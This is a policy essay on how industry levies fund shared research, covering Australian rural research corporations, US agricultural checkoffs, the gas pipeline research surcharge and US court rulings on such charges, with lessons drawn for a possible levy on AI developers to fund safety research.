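Farming depends on shared research because most farms are small. Suppose a plant breeder could spend $10 million to develop a wheat variety that resists a common fungus and is worth $2,000 to each of 20,000 farms. The industry would gain $40 million, but a farmer who paid for the work alone would lose almost all of the $10 million. The farmer couldn't easily charge the neighbours, since anyone with a few bags of the wheat can sow it and harvest more seed. If every farm paid $500, each would end up $1,500 better off.

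A few large firms might agree to a deal like this without a law, but more than 5,000 farmers would have to sign before any of them gained more than they paid. Companies have more reason to breed hybrid maize, because farmers normally buy new hybrid seed every year.

### Australia's research corporations

Producers in a few Australian industries started their own research levies in the early 1900s. An Australian parliamentary committee dates the first compulsory levy to 1936. The government added matching money, first for wool and then in other industries. By the late 1980s, people were worried about how much industries took part in planning the research. In response, the *Primary Industries Research and Development Act 1989* provided for research and development corporations, which use levies and public money to commission research.

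There are now 15 corporations, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Research and development corporations*. Five are statutory bodies, including those for grains and cotton. The agriculture minister appoints their directors on the advice of a selection committee. The other ten, such as Meat & Livestock Australia, are companies owned by their industries. Wool growers, for example, can become shareholders in Australian Wool Innovation and elect its directors.

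The companies became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when several industries wanted one organisation to handle both research and marketing. According to the Council of Rural Research and Development Corporations' *Empowering Rural Industries*, the 15 corporations together manage about $800 million a year (Australian figures here are in Australian dollars).

One of the statutory bodies, which trades as AgriFutures Australia, serves industries too small to support their own corporation. These included hay and other fodder, whose growers still had no statutory levy in 2016 and relied on AgriFutures and voluntary contributions, according to the Australian Government (2016).

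The corporations consult their industries but choose the research themselves, so farmers who pay a levy don't vote on each project. The corporations answer to both the government and levy payers, as the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and representation* describes. Their funding agreements restrict political activity and require independent performance reviews.

The minister must also name at least one organisation to represent the industry in dealing with each statutory corporation. For cotton, this is Cotton Australia. This gives farmers an organised way to complain, but it works badly if the organisation depends on the corporation for money. A government inquiry in 2011 recommended checking for this financial dependence.

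### How an industry gets a levy

An Australian industry that wants a new levy, or a different rate, has to submit a proposal showing that its members support it. Under the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Levy guidelines*, officials then assess whether the proposal is sound and advise the minister on the cost of collecting the levy, the burden on those who pay and the necessary changes to the law. A successful ballot therefore gives the minister strong evidence of support but doesn't create a levy by itself.

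The result can depend on how the industry counts the votes. An industry might have 900 small growers, who each sell $100,000 of produce a year, and 100 large ones, who each sell $10 million. If every grower has one vote, the small growers have 90% of the votes but would pay only 8% of a levy on sales. At a rate of 0.5%, they could vote to charge themselves $500 each and the large growers $50,000 each. If votes are in proportion to sales, the large growers can impose a levy that 90% of growers oppose.

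Wool growers vote every three years on a list of possible levy rates, which has included zero, and receive one vote for each $100 of levy they have paid. The range of rates makes it easy for them to cut the levy without abolishing it. A grower who thinks the research is useful but too expensive can vote for a lower rate, whereas a yes-or-no ballot would make them choose between the existing rate and losing the research.

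By the early 2020s, the laws behind this system were complicated, and some of their provisions were out of date. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Modernising the agricultural levies legislation* reported more than 50 pieces of legislation governing over 110 levies on more than 75 commodities.

Five new acts replaced the old levy laws on 1 January 2025. Meat & Livestock Australia's *New levy legislative framework in effect* (2025) lists three that impose the charges (excise levies, customs charges and levies on services), one that covers collection and one that covers paying the money out. Levies can now apply to some agricultural services as well as to products. The government kept the existing rates, purposes and recipients, and an industry that wanted to change them still had to submit a proposal. Rewriting the laws was probably much easier because no farmer's bill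 changed.

### Matching the farmers' money

The Australian government generally pays half of a corporation's eligible research spending, up to 0.5% of the industry's gross value of production (roughly the value of its annual output). For an industry with an annual output of $1 billion, the limit is $5 million.

If its farmers pay a research levy of 0.2%, they raise $2 million, the government adds $2 million and the corporation can spend $4 million. At a levy of 0.5%, farmers and the government pay $5 million each. At 0.8%, farmers pay $8 million but the government still pays only $5 million. Each extra dollar from farmers funds two dollars of research until the levy reaches 0.5%, and one dollar after that.

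Because matching applies only to research, farmers who give up a dollar of advertising get two dollars of research, up to the limit. If the industry thinks advertising and research are about equally useful, it should put its next dollar into research.

The economic argument for matching is that farmers don't keep all the benefits of better farming. If a new variety makes wheat cheaper to grow, competition may push down the price of bread. Suppose a $10 million project brings farmers $8 million and shoppers $22 million. Farmers will reject it if they have to pay the full cost, but with matching they pay $5 million and come out $3 million ahead.

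*Levy‐funded research choices by producers and society* (2004) analyses when farmers are likely to choose too little research from the country's point of view. The levy raises the cost of each unit by the same amount, while research may reduce costs mainly on the output that is most expensive to produce. If it does, and extra output also pushes down the price, farmers bear a larger share of the levy than they receive of the benefits, so they choose too little research. A matching grant can correct this, but the best size depends heavily on market conditions, so there is no general reason to expect a dollar-for-dollar match to be right.

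### The attempt to cut the subsidy

In February 2010 the government asked the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, to review the corporations. The commission's *Rural Research and Development Corporations inquiry report* (2011) found that the corporations had spent nearly $490 million on research and related advice to farmers in 2008–09, of which a little under $220 million came from the government.

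The Commission liked the basic model because farmers helped keep public money away from research of little practical use and adopted the results faster. But it thought the government was paying for a lot of research that farmers had good financial reasons to fund themselves. The matching rules also gave an industry no reason to raise its levy once it had reached the limit.

It recommended halving the limit on dollar-for-dollar matching to 0.25% of output, in equal steps over ten years. Above this limit, the government would add 20 cents for each extra dollar from farmers, with no maximum. The table shows how both systems would work for our $1 billion industry, assuming the corporation spends all the money on eligible research.

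| Research levy | Farmers pay | Government pays under current rules | Government pays under the Commission's plan | Total research under current rules | Total research under the Commission's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| 0.5% | $5 million | $5 million | $3 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| 0.8% | $8 million | $5 million | $3.6 million | $13 million | $11.6 million |
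| 1.5% | $15 million | $5 million | $5 million | $20 million | $20 million |

An industry with a 0.5% levy would have to raise it to about 0.67% to keep spending $10 million. The Commission expected private contributions to rise modestly and thought the corporations' total funding might even increase.

The dispute was about how farmers would have voted without the subsidy. If they would have paid $8 million, the government's $5 million increased research from $8 million to $10 million, and the other $3 million reduced the farmers' bill. If they would have kept paying $5 million, the subsidy added $5 million of research. If they would have abolished the levy, the subsidy was responsible for all $10 million.

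The Commission's draft report concluded that the extra research was probably "modest". Thomson and Webster (2010), in *Submission to Productivity Commission review of Rural Research and Development Corporations*, replied that the draft offered very little evidence for this. The draft itself suggested that without the subsidy some programmes would be narrower or slower, and it warned that a large, sudden cut might lead farmers to reduce their own contributions. Thomson and Webster also cited studies from other countries, which generally found that research subsidies didn't simply replace private money.

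They went too far in treating "modest" as "none". But they were right that the Commission needed better evidence for such a large change, and that comparing Australia's subsidies with other countries' couldn't settle how large a subsidy was appropriate.

The corporations had more to lose, and the Council of Rural Research and Development Corporations estimated in its *CRRDC submission to the Productivity Commission draft report on rural RDCs* (2010) that the draft plan would cost them about $110 million a year. The council argued that farmers might vote against paying for research even if they had good financial reasons to pay, and it doubted that every industry would vote for a higher levy to replace lost public money. John Mullen, an economist at Charles Sturt University, expected a smaller cut of about $75 million a year but called the plan a risky experiment, according to the university's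 *Productivity Commission threatens rural research*.

The government rejected the cut on 15 June 2011, the day it released the Commission's report. The Australian Government's *Preliminary response to the Productivity Commission report* (2011) called matching a "key pillar" of the model and said reducing it could jeopardise the partnership with industry. It also cited overwhelming support in the 295 submissions to the inquiry. That support isn't very surprising, since many people with an interest in the inquiry benefited from the subsidy.

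A year later, the Australian Government's *Rural Research and Development Policy Statement* (2012) said that a cut would reduce the total amount of research, but didn't estimate by how much. The government could have learned a lot by lowering the limit in two or three industries and watching the next levy votes. Instead it kept the limit at 0.5%, where it remains, and accepted less controversial recommendations such as regular independent reviews of each corporation.

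### American checkoffs

American checkoffs are named after the box farmers once ticked to join, as GAO's *Got Agricultural Research and Promotion Programs* (2018) explains. Payment is now mandatory. The 22 national programmes raised over $885 million in 2016, according to National Hog Farmer's *GAO suggests five changes checkoff programs oversight* (2017).

The beef checkoff charges sellers $1 per animal at each sale. A rancher who sells 200 calves owes $200, and a feedlot that later sells the same animals for slaughter owes another $200. The charge is the same for a calf worth $800 as for one worth $1,600. It has been $1 since the 1980s, so inflation has removed more than half its value.

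Soybean farmers pay 0.5% of the sale price. A farmer who sells 50,000 bushels at $10 each owes $2,500. If the price rises to $12, the charge rises to $3,000 without any change in the law. The soybean charge therefore keeps up with prices better than the beef charge, but the research budget shrinks when farmers' sales revenue falls. Both programmes split the money between national and state boards, so some of it pays for work on local conditions.

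The US secretary of agriculture appoints the members of the national boards from candidates nominated by industry organisations, as GAO's *Agricultural Marketing* (1993) describes, so farmers don't elect them directly. State cattle organisations nominate beef producers, for example, and state soybean boards nominate soybean farmers. A farmer who gets on badly with those organisations has little chance of being nominated.

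Farmers voted on the beef and soybean checkoffs only after collection had begun. Ranchers started paying in 1986 and approved the charge in 1988, with almost four-fifths of voters in favour. Soybean farmers started paying in 1991 and approved their charge in 1994, by about 54% to 46%. Collecting first gives a board time to show farmers what it can do, but it also lets the board spend farmers' money on winning their support before the vote.

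It is hard for soybean farmers to get another vote. The secretary has to ask them every five years whether they want one, but it is held only if at least 10% say yes. With 500,000 eligible farmers, that means 50,000 requests, of which no more than 10,000 can come from any one state. A farmer who mildly dislikes the checkoff probably won't bother to request a vote. The lack of a second vote is therefore weaker evidence of consent than Australia's regular wool ballots, although farmers have voted to end some other levies.

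Most people know checkoffs from their advertising, such as "Got Milk?" and "Pork: The Other White Meat". The $885 million covers both advertising and research, so it isn't directly comparable with PCORI's budget. The national beef board spends most of its money on activities such as advertising, consumer information and export marketing. Soybean boards give research a bigger role, including work on crop yields and new industrial uses for soybeans.

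Advertising appeals to a board that needs farmers' support, because a campaign can start within months and farmers can see it on television. A new soybean variety may take ten years, and some of the farmers who pay for it will have retired by then. Checkoffs also lack the Australian subsidy that makes research cheaper than advertising for levy payers. Some farmers object to paying for advertising they disagree with, and their complaints have reached the Supreme Court.

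### Checking how the boards spend the money

The US Department of Agriculture is supposed to make sure the boards follow the law. GAO's *Agricultural Promotion Programs* (2017) made five recommendations for improving this oversight, including reviewing subcontracts consistently to prevent misuse of the money. If a board pays an organisation $5 million and the organisation passes $2 million to an advertising agency, officials who check only the first contract don't know how the agency spent its share.

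GAO also found that the department didn't make sure certain documents were on the programmes' websites. Farmers could ask for information under the Freedom of Information Act. In a separate report with the same main title, GAO (2017) counted 104 requests about checkoffs in fiscal years 2012 to 2016, which took an average of 77 days to answer. Investigate Midwest's *FOIA requests to USDA checkoff programs rarely fulfilled* (2017) reports that the department met only about one in five in full. Some refusals may have been justified, for example to protect business secrets, but farmers can't judge a board properly if they can't find out where their money went.

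Farm Action, a group that campaigns against concentrated power in farming, wants Congress to intervene. Its *Checkoff Reform Bills Fact Sheet 2022* (2022) alleges that the department failed for five years to send Congress legally required financial reports on the dairy checkoff. Reformers are particularly concerned that boards can hire organisations that also lobby. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association, for example, is a major contractor for the beef checkoff and the cattle industry's main lobbying group. It can't spend checkoff money on lobbying, but the contracts may help pay for staff and offices that its lobbying side would otherwise have to fund alone.

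The Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act, which members of Congress have introduced several times, would stop boards from contracting with most organisations that lobby on farm policy. It would also require regular audits and make the boards publish their budgets and spending.

Supporters of the checkoffs reply that the law already bans lobbying with the money and that the department reviews the boards' budgets and advertising. They have some support from GAO, which found that oversight had improved since an internal inspection in 2012, after which the department wrote standard procedures and began reviewing its own work, according to FeedNavigator's *USDA could improve oversight of feed, producer check-off boards* (2017). An industry's main trade association may also know more about the industry than any other contractor. I still think the reformers are right about publishing the spending,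 because it would cost little and a well-run board would have little to lose.

### Research on harm to other people

Giving farmers a vote works best when they benefit from the research. They know which pests are ruining their crops, and they're more likely to use results they have paid for. A board that spends years on useless projects will also find it harder to win the next ballot.

But outsiders have no vote, which was also the main problem with Romer's industry boards. A board might, for example, have enough money for only one of two $1 million studies. The first would show growers how to save $5 million by timing their fertiliser better. The second would trace how fertiliser gets into rivers. It would save towns downstream $20 million but lead to new rules that cost growers $3 million. Even an honest board has good reason to choose the first study.

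The conflict isn't always so sharp. The Australian corporations argued in 2010 that nearly all farm research produces both public and private benefits. Better timing of fertiliser, for instance, could save growers money and keep some of it out of rivers. They said that some corporations were already spending significant amounts on research for the public good, and that where others weren't, the government was mostly to blame because it had never made its priorities clear.

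This is a fair defence of research that both makes farmers money and protects rivers, but it doesn't help much with research that would lead to expensive rules. Frontier Economics (2014), a consultancy, concluded that producers had little incentive to fund work on broad problems such as climate change and managing natural resources. It thought matching could help only if government representatives on the boards had more control over which research was chosen. Under the present rules, a government can pay half the cost of research it would not have chosen.

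The Productivity Commission wanted a separate body, Rural Research Australia, to fund research on the use of land and other resources across the whole sector. The government would have paid for it, starting with $5 million in each of the first two years, and the industry corporations would have concentrated on their own levy payers. The government refused, saying that the existing corporations could work together on this research. It had recently closed Land & Water Australia, a research corporation for natural resources that had no levy payers to defend its budget. Rural Research Australia would have had none either, so it might not have lasted.

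Thomson and Webster suggested keeping the industry corporations but reserving part of their money for research that mainly benefits people outside the industry. They pointed out that the meat industry is unusually well placed to judge research on reducing its own greenhouse gas emissions, even though most of the benefits go to other people. If our $1 billion industry had a research budget of $10 million, the law could reserve $3 million for such work. The government would be providing $5 million of the budget, so farmers would have little reason to complain that all of their levy was going to somebody else.

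The reserved money would need its own decision-makers, such as independent scientists and people who live downstream. Otherwise the growers' board could spend it on the most profitable project that still counted as environmental research. A levy for AI safety would have this problem with most of its budget.

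## Relying on a regulator's approval for the gas pipeline surcharge

The customers who paid for American gas research had no vote on it. They relied on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to check each year that the research was likely to benefit them. This lasted until competition gave the largest customers a way to stop paying.

The surcharge began during the gas shortages of the 1970s, when gas companies did most of their research separately. FERC's predecessor wanted a larger joint effort but found it hard to judge projects one at a time. In 1977 it offered to review the whole programme of a shared research body in advance and let pipelines recover their contributions from customers. The industry responded with the Gas Research Institute (GRI), whose first programme FERC approved in 1978.

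FERC wanted to spread the cost as widely and evenly as possible, so GRI's pipeline members added the same surcharge to every unit of gas they carried. The surcharge rose from an initial 0.12 cents per thousand cubic feet to 1.51 cents by 1988, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Silberman, 1989).

GRI had asked for 1.59 cents that year to support a $175 million budget. FERC trimmed the rate and approved GRI's five-year plan on condition that the surcharge didn't rise above the 1988 level, so 1.51 cents was probably close to the peak.

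In a second ruling on the same dispute, *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Wald (1991) calculated that the average household would have paid $1.89 on the roughly 125,000 cubic feet of gas it used a year. At the same rate, a factory that used a billion cubic feet would have paid $15,100, which helps explain why industrial users fought the surcharge so hard.

### The yearly test

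GRI sent FERC a budget for the next year and a five-year plan. FERC's staff reviewed them, outsiders commented, and the commissioners decided whether the programme had "a reasonable chance of benefitting the ratepayer in a reasonable period of time". (A ratepayer is a customer who pays a regulated price.) If FERC approved the budget, it also approved the pipelines' contributions.

The test was fairly easy to pass while gas was scarce. FERC regulates pipelines rather than appliances, but in 1981 the appeals court allowed GRI to study furnaces and water heaters because an efficient furnace would save gas and help keep prices down.

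By the late 1980s gas was plentiful, and GRI was looking for new ways to use it. Of about $150 million for research contracts in 1988, it planned to spend more than $82 million on appliances and other uses of gas. Much of that money was for markets where most customers preferred another fuel.

GRI's members carried or sold gas, so they stood to gain from new customers. Existing customers were paying for the research, and the extra demand might then raise their gas prices. The Process Gas Consumers Group, which represented industrial users, went to court.

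FERC argued that new customers would help pay for the pipelines, making transport cheaper for everyone. But the court had found in an earlier case that transport made up only about 15% of the average bill. On a $600 bill, transport would be $90 and gas $510. If new demand raised the price of gas by 3%, the customer would pay about $15 more, and transport would have to become 17% cheaper to make up for it.

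Silberman compared charging existing customers for research that might harm them to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army". The court told FERC to consider whether the research, if it succeeded, would leave existing groups of customers better off overall. FERC had to consider whether a project was meant to attract new customers and whether attracting them would push up prices, but it didn't have to calculate the costs and benefits of every project.

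FERC estimated that GRI's research on uses of gas would raise the price of gas by 15 cents per million British thermal units (roughly the energy in a thousand cubic feet of gas). Cheaper transport would save customers 8.3 cents, leaving them 6.7 cents worse off. That would cost the average household almost $9 a year, more than four times the surcharge.

A household could still gain. If it spent $600 a year on gas and bought a new furnace that used 10% less, it would save about $60. FERC approved all the research again, and the industrial users went back to court. Wald divided the disputed research into three groups, as FERC had:

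| Type of research | Example | GRI's estimate | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better versions of equipment customers already used | Home gas appliances | Savings of $2.4 billion and little new demand | Upheld |
| Extra equipment for existing gas customers | Gas air conditioning for homes with gas heating | Benefits 2.6 to 11.1 times the cost for most projects | Upheld, except for industrial refrigeration |
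| New uses, mainly for people who didn't rely on gas | Gas-powered vehicles and emission controls | 8% of savings to existing customers from emission controls, and none worth counting from vehicles | Struck down |

GRI's figures showed that the refrigeration project would cost customers more than it saved them. FERC had approved it partly because it would reduce pollution.

The emission controls were gas burners that cleaned up the exhaust from boilers running on other fuels. GRI expected savings of $5.66 billion a year, so even 8% would have given existing customers about $453 million. But GRI had reduced the estimated cost of the extra demand by more than 80%, reasoning that companies might not use the burners if gas became expensive. It hadn't reduced the savings, which would also shrink if fewer companies used the burners.

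FERC had approved the vehicle research mainly because it would make the air cleaner. The court ruled that this benefit didn't count because customers would receive it as citizens rather than as buyers of gas.

Such a test would suit AI safety research poorly. A study that prevented an AI system from helping criminals attack a hospital might do little for the developer's customers, and a regulator with FERC's instructions would have to ignore the benefit to the hospital's patients. A legislature that wants a regulator to approve safety research should state in the law that benefits to the public count.

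### How competition undid the surcharge

The surcharge cost pipelines nothing as long as customers paid the maximum price that FERC allowed. In the late 1980s, however, large customers began to demand discounts. Suppose a pipeline's maximum price was 50 cents per thousand cubic feet, including 1.5 cents for GRI, and a factory threatened to burn oil instead unless it got gas for 45 cents. The pipeline might agree rather than lose the sale. But GRI had assigned each pipeline a fixed share of GRI's yearly costs, which the pipeline owed whether or not it had collected the surcharge.

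If the pipeline carried a trillion cubic feet a year, its share might be $15 million. If it gave discounts on 40% of the gas and we count the surcharge as lost on those sales, it would collect only $9 million for GRI. Its shareholders would have to pay the other $6 million.

ANR and United, the two pipeline companies that resigned from GRI, gave this as their reason. GRI feared that others would follow, because each departure left more of the bill for the remaining members. If ten equal members shared costs of $150 million, each would pay $15 million. If two left, the other eight would have to pay almost $19 million each, unless GRI cut its budget.

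In 1993 FERC approved a settlement that let pipelines pass on to GRI only the surcharge they collected. It also let them take any discount out of the surcharge first, so a small discount cost the pipeline nothing. If a pipeline cut its price by half a cent, GRI received one cent instead of 1.5, and if it cut its price by 5 cents, GRI received nothing.

This protected shareholders but moved more of the cost to customers who couldn't bargain. A factory could often switch to oil, but a household with a gas furnace couldn't easily switch. Other changes in regulation were already having a similar effect. GAO (1993) explained that FERC's new pricing rules would shift more of the pipelines' fixed costs to customers who needed an uninterrupted supply, mainly local utilities serving homes and businesses. Industrial customers who could tolerate interruptions might pay less.

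FERC acknowledged that costs would shift between customers but thought the overall result was fair. The appeals court accepted this in 1994, reasoning that FERC had to find some way to keep GRI going.

Pipelines still wanted to leave GRI after the settlement. Koch Gateway, another pipeline, was trying to resign by 1996, and FERC said in its 1997 proposal that GRI's funding was less stable and less widely shared than ever. GRI suggested combining a new surcharge with a separate charge on local utilities and on pipelines operating within a single state. Many of those who would have paid more protested.

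### A surcharge nobody could avoid

In April 1997 FERC proposed to make part of the surcharge compulsory. Every interstate pipeline would have to collect that part on all the gas it carried, whether or not the pipeline belonged to GRI, and no customer could negotiate a discount on it. FERC's estimate of the paperwork covered 88 companies outside GRI that would have had to add the charge to their prices.

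The compulsory money would pay only for "core" research, which mainly benefited gas consumers in general and which no part of the industry could easily profit from. GRI had identified about $90 million of this research in its 1997 programme, in areas such as safety, the environment and basic science. If pipelines carried as much chargeable gas as GRI's 1988 request implied, a surcharge of about 0.8 cents would have covered it, costing the average household about $1 a year.

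Companies that wanted other research, such as work on gas-powered vehicles, would pay for it voluntarily. GRI estimated these payments at $45 million to $70 million a year. Customers who contributed could help manage the money.

This was a sensible way to divide the bill, but it was hard to apply. Six of GRI's twelve research units did work that could fall into either category. For example, research on home heating might save energy for everybody or mainly help one manufacturer sell a new boiler. FERC planned to examine the core projects individually, a task its predecessor had found difficult in the 1970s.

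Most speakers at a public conference that March had wanted GRI to survive. The Environmental Protection Agency feared that companies wouldn't fund its environmental research on their own. William Hogan, a professor and member of GRI's board, warned that free-riding would eventually make voluntary funding collapse. The American Public Gas Association, which represented publicly owned utilities, argued that customers who negotiated discounts benefited from the research as much as anyone else.

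The critics included the Fertilizer Institute, whose members used a lot of gas, and Pennsylvania's official consumer advocate. Several groups of local utilities preferred to keep payment voluntary.

FERC commissioner Donald Santa supported holding the debate but doubted the case for a mandatory surcharge. Congress and regulators had controlled gas prices when GRI began, but by 1997 companies traded gas in a competitive market. He asked why gas customers should have to pay what amounted to a tax when the electricity industry's research institute had managed without one.

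Santa was right that FERC needed a fresh justification, since the shortage that had led to GRI's creation was over. But the electricity institute wasn't a very reassuring example, since competition had already led Southern California Edison to leave it. FERC's stronger argument was that more than three years of voluntary funding had already cut GRI's programme below a level worth paying for.

FERC may have proposed the compulsory charge too late. Large customers were used to avoiding the surcharge, so having to pay it would have felt like a new cost. If FERC had banned discounts on the surcharge when they first became common, it would still have met opposition, but fewer customers would have had something to lose.

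### The settlement that ended it

The pipelines' trade association responded in the summer of 1997 with a plan to make all of GRI's funding voluntary from 2003. GRI's board adopted the plan, perhaps because it preferred several years of fairly secure income to a long fight. FERC sent the matter to a settlement judge because some parts of the industry hadn't been involved in the negotiations.

Pipelines, gas producers, consumer groups and many local utilities agreed on a slower phase-out in 1998. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) gives the amounts:

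| Year | Industry funding for GRI | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $164 million | Core and other |
| 1999 | $132 million | Core and other |
| 2000 | $98 million | Core and other |
| 2001 | Up to $70 million | Core only |
| 2002 to 2004 | Up to $60 million a year | Core only |

Pipelines could still discount the surcharge. Some East Coast utilities objected that this was unfair to customers in regions where pipelines gave fewer discounts. They also thought seven years was too long.

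In return for up to $644 million, GRI accepted that the surcharge would end by 31 December 2004. All the parties promised not to propose or support extending it. They made no exception for the failure of voluntary funding, which FERC had predicted only a year earlier.

### The request for five more years

GRI combined with another research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). In July 2004, with the surcharge about to end, GTI asked FERC for a new one of 0.56 cents for roughly every thousand cubic feet of gas, to raise $48 million a year from 2005 to 2009. GTI planned to spend $19 million a year on local gas networks, $11 million on long-distance pipelines, $7 million each on gas supply and appliances, and $4 million on administration.

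The American Gas Association, which represented local utilities, estimated that the proposal would cost a household 67 cents a year (Lorenzetti, 2004, *GTI debates*). The US Department of Transportation also supported the request, because pipelines were ageing and the industry was spending less on research into their safety. Other supporters included the pipelines' trade association, the national association of state utility regulators and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

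Gas producers and industrial users led the opposition. The producers complained that GTI had neglected exploration and production, and thought voluntary, private and federal money could pay for the necessary research. Some electricity generators, a few pipelines and the national association of state consumer advocates also objected. The advocates did so even though GTI presented the research as a benefit to the consumers they represented.

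GTI argued that it was a separate organisation from GRI and had never signed the settlement. FERC rejected this in November 2004. GRI's members had all become members of GTI, and a single board ran the combined organisation, which had collected about $200 million under the settlement since 2000. FERC concluded that GTI couldn't accept the money and ignore the promise that came with it.

FERC also no longer believed that research needed compulsory funding. GTI already received about $42 million a year for research from other sources, including $17 million from local utilities, and FERC thought the industry would pay for more if it wanted more. FERC was also tired of the "acrimony" that had accompanied every GRI application.

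The legal argument was convincing, but the economic one was weaker. The $42 million showed that some organisations would pay for some research, but not that they would pay for research that mostly benefited others, which was the kind of work the surcharge was meant to fund. FERC suggested that individual pipelines could ask to recover research costs through their own prices. A pipeline that did so would have to charge more than its competitors for research that helped them all.

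### What happened to the research

Industry funding under the settlement had already fallen from $164 million in 1998 to no more than $60 million in 2004, and then the surcharge ended. If GTI's other income stayed at $42 million, its yearly research budget would have been about a quarter of what the surcharge alone was meant to provide in 1998, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress wasn't planning to fill the gap, and Lorenzetti reported that a spending bill under discussion in 2004 would slightly reduce the Energy Department's gas research budget.

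GTI turned to the states for research funding. In Edelstein (2006), *Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein*, a GTI official asked Missouri's utility regulator to let a local gas company, Atmos Energy, charge its customers for research. GTI had at least 14 projects in mind for Atmos and its customers, ten on running gas networks and four on using gas. Edelstein had a reason to be pessimistic because he was asking for money, but he warned that four projects for low-income customers, including a cheap and efficient heating system, wouldn't be funded unless state regulators approved a surcharge.

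Missouri's regulator had opposed the federal surcharge two years earlier. Edelstein had already testified to regulators in six other states. Even if many states agreed to pay, funding the research state by state would recreate the free-rider problem between them, because a better leak detector developed with Missouri's money would work equally well in Kansas.

### Competition and other levies

GRI's experience shows the risk of collecting an industry levy through prices that a regulator controls. The surcharge worked only until customers could bargain instead of paying the full regulated price. Pipelines could also leave GRI, so even a company that valued the research had reason to worry about funding work that would benefit rivals who didn't contribute.

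A charge that the law imposes on every seller need not disappear when a seller offers discounts. Under a 0.1% levy, our example AI developer owes $50 million on its revenue of $50 billion. If it cuts its prices by 10% and sells the same amount, its revenue falls to $45 billion and it owes $45 million. Under the gas industry's 1993 rules, which subtracted discounts from the surcharge first, the same price cut would have reduced the payment to zero.

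Customers could still weaken such a levy by switching to sellers that didn't have to pay it. Gas competed with oil and electricity, neither of which carried GRI's surcharge, so some customers could have avoided even FERC's compulsory charge by switching fuels. A levy on AI developers would have the same weakness if it exempted foreign companies that sold similar services in the country. But few customers would change supplier just to avoid a 0.1% levy.

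## Choosing a legal form that survives a court challenge

When gas customers took FERC to court, the judges mainly considered whether the agency had justified its decisions. AI developers would probably raise more basic objections to a research levy. They might argue that an agency had no power to impose it, that it forced them to pay for speech they disagreed with, or that a state had no right to charge them. A company that owed $50 million a year could afford good lawyers, and if it won a refund in the fourth year of a five-year study, the research body might already have spent the money.

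### Who can impose a tax or a fee

Congress can tax a company without giving it anything in return, but a federal agency can't do this on its own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to charge cable television systems 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the roughly $1.1 million it spent regulating them. It relied on a 1952 law that lets agencies charge fair fees for their services, taking account of cost, "value to the recipient", public policy and other relevant facts.

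In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court read the federal law on agency fees narrowly. It reasoned that a fee pays for a benefit that other people don't receive, such as a licence to broadcast. Regulating cable television also protected viewers, so the FCC couldn't charge cable companies the full cost. Otherwise an agency would be "in search of revenue in the manner of an Appropriations Committee". On the same day, the Court rejected annual charges on the gas and electricity industries because a company owes a fee only if it has applied for something or received a specific service.

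Suppose a federal AI office spends $20 million testing models at developers' request and $80 million on research that benefits everybody. Under the 1952 law it could probably recover the $20 million from the developers, but not the $80 million.

Congress can solve this problem by stating clearly that it wants the industry to pay. In 1986 it told the secretary of transportation to recover the cost of federal pipeline safety programmes from pipeline operators. Mid-America Pipeline was billed $53,023.52 for 8,272 miles of pipe, at $6.41 a mile. The company paid under protest and sued. It argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress had to give an official much stricter instructions than usual before letting the official set a tax.

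In *Skinner, Secretary of Transportation v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a charge on pipeline operators. The justices didn't decide whether the charge was a tax, because the same test applied either way. The Los Angeles Times' headline, *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache*, was wrong on this point. Congress only had to give the secretary enough guidance for a court to check whether he had followed it. The case is especially useful for a research levy because the costs that operators had to cover included research.

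Congress had limited the secretary's discretion in five ways, and an AI levy could copy all of them:

| Limit in the pipeline law | Possible equivalent for an AI levy |
|---|---|
| Only operators covered by two safety acts pay | Only developers above a stated size and training threshold pay |
| The money can pay only for work under those acts | The money can pay only for safety research, as the law defines it |
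| The secretary can't set fees case by case | Every developer pays under the same schedule |
| Fees depend on miles, volume carried over distance, revenue or a combination | The levy depends on AI revenue |
| Total fees can't exceed 105% of what Congress provides for the work | Total receipts can't exceed a stated sum |

If Congress provided $10 million for pipeline safety, for example, the secretary could collect no more than $10.5 million.

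If Congress tells the IRS to collect the levy like a tax, as it did with the PCORI fee, companies will generally have to pay it first and claim a refund later, because the Anti-Injunction Act generally stops them from suing to block a federal tax. Research can then continue during a court challenge. Starting the bill in the House of Representatives would also avoid a dispute over the constitutional rule that bills for raising revenue must start there, although a charge that funds a single programme may be exempt.

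### Paying for speech that payers reject

A levy can be within Congress's taxing power and still violate the payers' freedom of speech. One federal law made mushroom companies pay up to a cent per pound, and most of the money went to advertising. United Foods, a Tennessee company, refused to pay for advertisements that promoted all mushrooms alike because it wanted customers to think its own were better.

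In United States v. United Foods (2001), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for a mushroom company that objected to a compulsory charge for advertising. California fruit growers had lost a similar case four years earlier, but their advertisements were part of a wider scheme that controlled how they sold their fruit. Mushroom growers were otherwise free to compete, and the main purpose of their charge was to fund advertising.

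Some beef producers objected to their checkoff for much the same reason. Its advertisements promoted beef in general, but these producers wanted to persuade customers that American beef, or a particular breed, was better. They lost 6–3 in Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association (2005). The government argued that the advertisements were its own speech, an argument it had raised too late in the mushroom case. Congress had set the general message, and the secretary of agriculture could reject any wording in the advertisements. Taxpayers can't withhold money because they disagree with what the government says, and the Court held that the same rule applied to a charge on one industry.

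An independent research institute can't easily rely on the beef ruling. The court upheld the checkoff because the government controlled its message, but an institute loses much of its value if a minister can edit its findings. If the institute reported that a developer's model often deceives its users, the developer could argue that the institute is a private speaker and that the law can't make the company pay for the institute's criticism.

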